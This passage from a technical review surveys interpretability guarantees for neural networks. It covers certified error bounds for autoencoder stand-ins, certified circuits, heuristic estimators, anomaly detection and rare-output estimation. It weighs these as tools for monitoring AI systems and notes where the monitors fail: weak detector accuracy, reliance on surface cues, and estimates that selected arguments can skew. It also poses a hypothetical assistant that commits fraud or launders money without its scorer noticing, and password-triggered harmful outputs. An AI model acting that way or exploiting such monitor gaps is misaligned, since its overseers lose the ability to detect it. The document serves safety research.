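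Overlap here is the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, a search of these boxes found points where overlap with the original sentence averaged only 0.27, so about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features remained. These points lie between and around the recorded values, so 0.27 does not measure the effect of an actual synonym swap, and a real sentence might never produce such a point. GPT-2's transcoder had a higher overlap of 0.70, or about 16 features. In the worst layers of the other four models' replacement networks, about 11 to 15 features remained. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.05, or about two features.

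A person who monitors a model through its features could therefore read two different meanings into requests that ask for the same thing. However, a stable list of features is not enough to make a stand-in trustworthy. One that always displayed the same 20 features would have an overlap of 1 and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the stand-in's error. For a transcoder $T$ and the MLP that it replaces, they look for a number $\delta$ such that

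$$\max_j\big|\mathrm{MLP}(x)_j-T(x)_j\big|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box},$$

where $j$ runs over the numbers in the output. For an autoencoder, they compare the reconstruction with $x$ itself. A verifier of the kind that checks aircraft controllers proves an upper limit on the largest error, and a search for bad cases supplies a lower limit. The calculation is feasible because the stand-in has only one non-linear layer, although that layer is very wide. It took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

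At layer 1, the certified error of GPT-2's autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own values changed between the reworded sentences. Both the certified error and the lower limit on the error grew in later layers, so the increase was not just due to a loose proof. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later layers of these stand-ins are arguably too unfaithful to interpret.

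#### What retraining improved

They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the range of errors possible anywhere in a box. This cut the certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on the original sentences from 74 to 14, which makes the description easier to read.

The remaining error was large. The median limit was about 50, while the box for a typical sentence extended only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the limit was above 870. The benefit of retraining depended on the size of the box. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes that extended 0.1 in every direction, retraining reduced the median limit from 320 to 95. With boxes of 0.01, it raised the limit from 11 to 30, probably because the retrained autoencoder had lost some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

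Retraining did little to keep the features stable. The verifier could prove that 2 or 3 of the top 20 features stay in the list throughout the box, but it could not prove this for the rest. For each feature, it calculates the lowest strength the feature can have and counts the feature as safe if fewer than 20 others could reach that strength. This rule is cautious, because the others might never all be strong at once. But the search for bad cases also showed no substantial improvement in stability.

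Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Its most likely next token changed for 21% of the one-synonym variants, so its own computation is sensitive to wording, and a faithful stand-in should show different features for some of them. But a change of next token need not be a mistake, since two words may be almost equally likely. Without knowing which changes in the model matter, we cannot say how stable a good stand-in's features should be.

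#### What the boxes cover

Ladner and Althoff had to run the model on the reworded sentences to build each box, so they could have measured the stand-in's error on those sentences directly. The proof therefore adds a guarantee only for the other points in the box. Some of these points presumably come from sentences that nobody tried, but the only way we know to tell whether the guarantee covers a new sentence is to run it through the model and check whether its values fall inside the box.

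Each guarantee also covers only one layer, because Ladner and Althoff built a separate box for each layer from observed values. To join the guarantees into one for the whole model, they would have to prove that every input in one layer's box produces an output inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Enlarging them would weaken the error bounds, so they suggest retraining the language model as well, to make its layers less sensitive. They acknowledge that even with a proof for the whole model, a faithful stand-in could lack a feature for some dangerous concept, which an auditor would then never notice.

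### What two certificates for circuits prove

Researchers can look for a circuit inside the original network instead of training a stand-in. *Certified Circuits* and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* both give guarantees for circuits, but the guarantees cover different changes.

Certified Circuits addresses changes to the examples that researchers use to find a circuit, such as a set of crocodile photographs. It deletes each example with a fixed probability, usually 60% for images, and runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps only the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits. If the required share is $\tau$ and the deletion probability is $p$, the number of edits that the certificate covers is

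$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, the formula gives $r=1$, so the certificate covers inserting, deleting or replacing one photograph. Covering five edits at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, which is harder for the circuit-finding method when there are few examples to start with.

The theorem as printed is slightly too strong. It states that a component certified as part of the circuit remains certified after the edits. Suppose the circuit-finding method includes a neuron unless one particular photograph is present. Without that photograph, the neuron appears in every run. If somebody adds the photograph, the neuron appears only in the 60% of runs that delete the photograph, which is below the required 95%, so the neuron is no longer part of the circuit. The formula supports a weaker guarantee,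 that the neuron still appears in more than half the runs.

Because this method never analyses the weights, it works on fairly large networks, including three standard image classifiers and GPT-2. Formal Mechanistic Interpretability uses a verifier, so its networks are much smaller. They classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, or process images from an aircraft-taxiing data set. The verifier tested circuits on every small alteration of the given images. Circuits found by an ordinary method, which checks agreement only on sample images, passed in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits all passed and were only slightly larger, but finding one for the small photographs took about 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

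A circuit's output also depends on the values we assume for the rest of the network, which researchers often set to zero. Formal Mechanistic Interpretability presents a method that can instead prove that the circuit agrees with the network for all values the other parts take over a region of inputs. Circuits found by setting the other parts to zero passed this stricter test in 38% to 58% of cases.

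| Work | What it proves | Changes it covers | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Circuits* | A component keeps its majority of votes, at 99.9% confidence | A few edits to the examples used to find the circuit | Standard image classifiers and GPT-2 |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | All small alterations of given images | Small image networks |
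| Ladner and Althoff | The stand-in's error at one layer stays below a limit | All internal values in a box around those of reworded sentences | Five language models with up to 2.6 billion weights |

None of these proofs covers an arbitrary new distribution. Certified Circuits reports large gains on shifted data, but these are experimental results. On a set of especially difficult photographs, its circuits for an image classifier reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network.

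These figures are less impressive than they look. The test ran each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100%. The paper also reports each method's accuracy at whichever circuit size worked best on the shifted photographs, a size nobody would know before deployment. On GPT-2, where the full model was already accurate on most tasks, the largest gain on shifted prompts was from 85% to 91%.

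A stable circuit can still be wrong. If every crocodile photograph shows a riverbank, neurons that respond to riverbanks can appear in the circuit in every run. Similarly, comparing hospitals won't reveal a stamp that they all use.

### Finding faults within a stated scope

Finding and repairing faults is easier to defend if its supporters don't also hope for a guarantee that covers all inputs, which would need a description of the model without exceptions. Finding a fault takes only one confirmed example, and engineers can often confirm it without trusting the description that led them to it. If a classifier's features suggest that it relies on a hospital's stamp, they can erase the stamp from some scans and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the fault is real, even if the description is wrong in other respects.

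Interpretability could also help researchers decide which features to suspect and test, as in the test that recoloured the corner pixel. *Certified Circuits* analysed a network's circuit for digital watches, and many of the neurons it left out responded to hands and wrists. This suggests testing the network on photographs of watches lying on a table.

Méloux and colleagues consider a similar defence of explanations that are not unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and both are useful. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network for a stated purpose. However, the comparison holds only within the stated scope, because two descriptions of a network, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, may agree on every tested input and differ on the next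 one.

A more practical objection is that different mechanisms can perform the same function, which is called multiple realisability. Formal Mechanistic Interpretability gives a small example in which a network's output always equals its second input, $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ directly, while two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$, whose exclusive or is also $x_2$. The single component and the pair are both valid circuits, so finding one does not show that the other is absent.

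A repair can fail when more than one part of a network causes the same fault. Suppose a scan classifier changes its diagnosis if either of two groups of neurons detects a stamp. Disabling only one group leaves the fault in place, because the other still works, so an engineer who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Comparing diagnoses for scans with and without stamps after the repair would reveal the remaining fault for the stamps tested. It would not reveal a third group of neurons that responds only to another hospital's stamp.

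Multiple realisability also limits how long a result stays useful. A retrained network may perform the same task with different parts, as some of the networks trained on modular addition did. Engineers would then have to search for the faulty parts again, but could reuse their tests with edited scans.

Supporters of scoped debugging must also explain how to tell whether an input is within the scope. For a scan classifier, engineers can specify the scanner, the hospital and the type of scan. A general-purpose language model has no known distribution of use, so its developers would need an automatic check. The score that Suresh and colleagues propose is one candidate, but when a fifth of the words had typing errors, many damaged texts scored no differently from clean ones.

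## Estimates from a network's structure where proofs are out of reach

A proof about a network must cover the worst case for every part it leaves unexplained, which usually makes the result vacuous for a large network. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, therefore looks for something weaker than proof. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for this in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. A large network might behave well outside its training distribution even though no compact proof of this exists, and even if one exists, people may be unable to find it.

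They propose heuristic estimates instead. A heuristic estimate is a best guess at a quantity, derived from a network's structure, that further arguments can revise. It doesn't have to be certain, but it follows from formal steps that a computer can process, as a proof does, so nobody has to understand the network as a whole. In the example of structureless error, a proof has to allow for the worst case of 32,768, whereas a heuristic estimate would use the typical size of 181.

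### Guessing a sum of digits

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sum of 20 digits, the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Before we calculate any of them, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so the best guess for the sum is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$.

The square root of 101 is 10.049875…, so its sixth decimal digit is 5. We replace one guess of 4.5 with a 5 and learn nothing about the other 19 digits. The table compares the estimate with what we could prove at each stage.

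| Digits calculated | Estimate | Provable range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 to 180 |
| The first (5) | 90.5 | 5 to 176 |
| The first two (5 and 4) | 90 | 9 to 171 |
| All 20 | 78 | 78 |

The first estimate was off by 12, about the typical error for a sum of 20 random digits, but it was still far more informative than the provable range.

The guess relies on the presumption of independence, which means we treat two parts of a calculation as unrelated until an argument shows that they are related. Mathematicians often reason like this. For example, roughly one in a billion whole numbers near $e^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ is prime, so a stretch of a trillion such numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. Christiano and colleagues are confident that the true count lies between 500 and 2,000, but proving it might require checking the numbers by brute force.

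They also want an estimator's errors to be unpredictable from what it already takes into account. Suppose an estimator started at 80 in the digit example, although it had every reason to expect that calculating the digits would raise its estimate to 90 on average. It should have started at 90. Write $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ for the estimate of a quantity $Y$ in light of a set of arguments $\Pi$. If $\Pi'$ contains only some of those arguments, then

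$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In words, the best guess at a later, better-informed estimate is the current estimate.

### Passing means and covariances through layers

For a neural network, the quantity $Y$ might be its average output or average loss. Testing estimates $Y$ by running the network on many inputs. A heuristic estimator can instead start from a description of the input distribution and work out, layer by layer, how the weights change that distribution.

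Consider a small network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It computes

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

We want the average of $y$. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ have mean 0 and variance 1, so each inner ReLU's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If we assume the two outputs are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. The positive part of a Gaussian with that mean and variance averages 0.329, which is our first estimate.

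However, the two are related, because the weights make both depend on $x_1$. The covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 0.6. Each ReLU has an average slope of one half here, so the covariance of their outputs is roughly a quarter of that, or 0.15. This lowers the variance of the difference to 0.382 and the estimate to 0.247.

The true average is 0.178. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, although it is exactly 0 on the 35% of inputs where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both negative. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of values, so a Gaussian usually fits much better.

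*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses these rules for means and covariances and extends them to higher cumulants. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and the third and higher measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more of them takes more computation but can give a better estimate.

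### Ordinary outputs with unusual causes

One proposed use of heuristic estimates is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for inputs on which a network does well for a different reason than in training. For example, a financial assistant might score well in training by making sensible trades, then score well in use by laundering money in a way that the scoring program doesn't detect.

Christiano and colleagues would first search for arguments $\Pi$ that explain the low training loss. Without any arguments, the estimator should treat the network as if its weights were random and predict a high loss. Good arguments bring the prediction down to the observed level. On a new input $x^*$, the detector then calculates

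$$G\big(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \Pi\big),$$

where $M$ is the network and $L$ is the loss. If this estimate is high but the actual loss is low, the old reasons do not explain the new success, and the detector flags the input.

A similar detector could compare outputs instead of losses. Suppose a network has learned the switching rule from the red-pixel example. We can explain its training accuracy without mentioning the switch, because the pixel was always red. That explanation would not account for its answer to a yellow-pixel photograph, so the detector would flag the photograph in both the plain world and the switching world. A flag therefore means only that the answer has a new cause, which may be harmless.

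One objection is that an explanation of the training behaviour might also cover the bad behaviour. Suppose the assistant considers fraud on every training example and always decides against it. A full explanation of its training scores would include this decision, so it might also explain the input on which the assistant decides to commit fraud. A possible reply is to flag any input that some adequate explanation of the training behaviour fails to cover. One adequate explanation would replace the decision with a constant "no", and it would fail on the input that leads to fraud. But this rule could also flag many harmless inputs, since a simplified explanation may leave out rare but legitimate reasoning. Settling the question requires a precise definition of an explanation.

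Christiano and colleagues suggest applying a similar estimator to a fast network that imitates a slower, more trusted one. Given an explanation of why the two networks agree in training, the estimator could use the fast network's internal values on a new input to predict the slow network's answer. If the reason for their agreement no longer applied, this prediction could differ from the fast network's own answer.

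#### Experiments with Alice and Bob

Nobody has a heuristic estimator that can explain a language model, so experiments have used simpler detectors, which compare a model's internal values on new inputs with those on trusted ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested such detectors on models trained to answer differently depending on whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. The detectors learned which internal values are normal from Alice's prompts and then had to flag Bob's prompts. Alice and Bob give the same answer to some questions, so the answer alone is not always enough to identify which character the model is imitating.

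The detectors did significantly better than chance on average but misclassified many examples. They generally worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, a language model of similar size. On every Llama data set that did not involve arithmetic, their average AUROC (also called AUC) was below 0.8, and it was often close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Even an AUROC of 0.8 would be poor for a safety monitor. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC that catches 90% of the anomalies also flags about 54% of normal inputs.

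The researchers also suspected that the detectors were recognising the names "Alice" and "Bob" rather than a change in how the model reached its answer, so they repeated the test with a larger variety of names. On every task except modular addition, detection did not improve, and in many cases it got much worse. So at least some of the earlier success probably came from a superficial cue in the prompt, which a real anomaly might not provide.

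### How often would a rare output occur?

The second proposed use is low-probability estimation, which tries to estimate how often a network would produce a harmful output when that output is too rare to measure by testing. This matters under distribution shift because rare inputs can become common, especially if an attacker chooses them. If a harmful output has a probability of one in a billion in training, and no input becomes more than a million times as likely in use, the density-ratio bound limits the output's probability in use to one in a thousand. Confirming the one-in-a-billion figure would take about three billion tests without a failure.

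Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating these probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a harmful output, they chose a token and estimated how often the model would predict it next. They used eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the target.

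Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the target appears only when two particular tokens occur together, each with probability one in 1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If we raise each token's probability to one half, the target appears in a quarter of our samples. Each of these samples was 250,000 times less likely under the original distribution, so we weight it by $1/250{,}000$, and the estimate is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac{1}{250{,}000}$, or one in a million. Both methods use gradients to choose which tokens to favour. One changes the probability of each token separately, while the other can also search for useful combinations.

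The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary samples. The simpler one fits a Gaussian curve to the gaps between the target's score and the highest score. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the presumption of independence. It splits the model's final internal values on each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one sample with the second part from another. With 65,000 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

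Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, followed by extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. If a harmful output appears only after a secret password, the search will probably fail. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate also does much the same thing as adversarial training, a common technique in which developers find triggering inputs and add them to the training data. An estimate that doesn't require a triggering input might let developers reduce the probability of failures that nobody has found.

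#### Which estimator is best depends on the cost of errors

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with this comparison. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest targets, and Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment would be impossible in deployment, where nobody would know the true probabilities.

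The measure also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, it is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. This may suit a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

Parulekar and Liu also questioned the presumption of independence in Quadratic Logit Decomposition, since uncorrelated values can still be dependent. Suppose that both parts of the internal values become very large on the same inputs, one in every 10,000, each with a random sign, and that the target appears when both are large and positive. The true probability is one in 40,000. The random signs make the parts uncorrelated, but treating them as independent gives an estimate of one in 400 million. The method underestimates in this example,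 but it mostly overestimated in the experiments.

The new method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it might treat a probability of one in a million as six steps of one in ten. At each step it keeps the internal values that come closest to producing the target and generates new ones near them. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method has no guarantee for a real model either, since it searches a fitted distribution of internal values that may not match the true one.

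### Cheaper than sampling for random networks

The strongest mathematical result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of one such network over Gaussian inputs without running it on any inputs. They use that network's weights to propagate cumulants from layer to layer.

For a network with $n$ units in each layer, ordinary sampling needs computation proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only $n/\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, units that compute polynomials, and a target error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. They believe it extends to other units, including ReLUs.

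They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples to establish the correct averages. On networks with two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It also did poorly on narrow networks, where tracking higher-order cumulants could make the estimate worse. These comparisons measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on minor operations that add little to that count.

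The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. With a budget equal to about 5,700 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,700. The new method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, roughly two in a million.

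#### Training on the estimate

Developers could also use such an estimate for mechanistic training, which adjusts a network's weights to lower its estimated loss. Suppose a dangerous event has a probability of one in a million and a loss of ten million. It adds 10 to the average loss, but a training run with 10,000 examples will almost certainly not include it. An accurate mechanistic estimate would include the event's contribution at every step, so the network could learn to avoid a failure that never occurred in training.

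As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. Mechanistic training worked well, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random during training.

#### Why training breaks the guarantee

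The theorem limits the average squared error over random choices of weights. If that average is $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1% of random networks can have an error above $10\varepsilon$. But training finds weights that work together to produce a low loss, and these could easily belong to the exceptional 1%. The estimator also relies on the absence of the relations between weights that make a trained network useful.

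Wu and colleagues hope to divide trained weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a remainder they can still treat as random. They expect that identifying the structure will require a record of the training process as well as the final weights, but they have not yet shown how to do this. They also need a way to handle real data, because their method starts from an exact formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for photographs or conversations.

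### Obstacles to a general estimator

#### Combining arguments

A general estimator has to combine different arguments about the same quantity, which can be surprisingly hard. Christiano and colleagues studied the average product of several Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables with covariances $C_{ij}$, it is

$$C_{12}C_{34} + C_{13}C_{24} + C_{14}C_{23},$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have about 655 million such terms, and 40 have about $3\times10^{23}$.

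Suppose two arguments each give the sum of 100 of these terms. If they cover different terms, we should add the two sums. If they cover the same terms, we should give each sum a weight of one half to avoid double counting. If they share 50 terms, the best weight is two thirds (averaged over random covariances). So we need to know how many terms they share. A short argument can cover an enormous number of terms by grouping them, and Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the terms that two such arguments share is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Nobody expects a fast general method for that.

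The proof applies only to exact weights, and only to estimates that are weighted sums of the two arguments. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that more complicated combinations don't avoid the problem. They found a method that gives approximately correct weights, but it can be very slow when the arguments cover nearly the same terms.

#### Choosing a reference distribution

The weights in this example are best on average over a chosen distribution of covariances, and a different choice could give different weights. Christiano and colleagues consider this perhaps the greatest limitation of judging an estimator by its average error. We can describe a typical random network, but it is much less clear which collection of networks a particular trained language model should represent. Christiano and colleagues would prefer a standard that needs no such distribution, but have not found a satisfactory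 one.

Low-probability estimation also needs a distribution of inputs. Developers can infer little about conversations in Spanish from an estimate for random Spanish tokens. For a general-purpose language model, they would have to specify a distribution of future requests, or choose a very broad one and assume that no request is far more likely in use than under that distribution.

#### Leaky abstractions

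An exact abstraction would keep all the information needed to compute the next step. Means and covariances are enough for a layer that only computes weighted sums, but not for a ReLU. The abstraction is therefore leaky, meaning that details it has discarded affect the next step.

Approximating a unit's input by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance can cause large errors. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a ReLU an average output of 0.40. A variable that is 0 on 99% of inputs and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability has the same mean and variance, but gives an average output of only 0.05. If the next unit responds only to values above 5, it would practically never respond under the Gaussian approximation, but it responds on one input in 200.

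Christiano and colleagues suggest training a richer model of the internal values at every layer, one that is consistent from each layer to the next and explains the behaviour in question. They do not yet know what form the model should take or how to measure the quality of an explanation. Nearly every abstraction of a real network will omit some details that affect the network's behaviour. How much those details matter depends on the inputs, as faithfulness does.

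### What is lost when an estimate replaces a proof

When too little of a network's structure is known, a proof method returns a weak or vacuous bound, while a heuristic estimator returns a number that may be wrong with no sign of the error. The estimator relies on the presumption of independence, so it treats any relation it has no argument for as absent. If a network contains a switch that no argument covers, the estimate will leave out the switch's effects.

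An estimate can mislead even when every argument behind it is true. In the digit example, the square roots of 104, 110, 114 and 116 have sixth digits of 9, 8, 8 and 9. Someone who calculated all 20 digits but reported only these four would raise the estimate from 90 to 106, although the true sum is 78. A proof based on the same four digits would still be correct, because it would show only that the sum lies between 34 and 178.

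This matters because a computer would probably have to search for the arguments about a large network. If the search rewards low estimates of harm, it may favour arguments that leave out the dangerous parts. Christiano and colleagues mention one possible safeguard, which is to penalise an argument for every calculation it contains, so that short explanations score better than long lists of selected facts. They acknowledge that this would help in the search for good arguments but would not prevent selected ones from misleading the estimator. We think mechanistic training carries a similar risk, because it might lower the estimated probability of harm either by making the network safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low.

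Researchers can check an estimator against known answers only where calculating those answers is feasible. Wu and Hilton used billions of samples to check probabilities down to about one in a billion on models with at most four layers. A developer who relied on an estimate of one in a trillion for a large language model would have to assume that the estimator stays accurate for much rarer events in a very different network.
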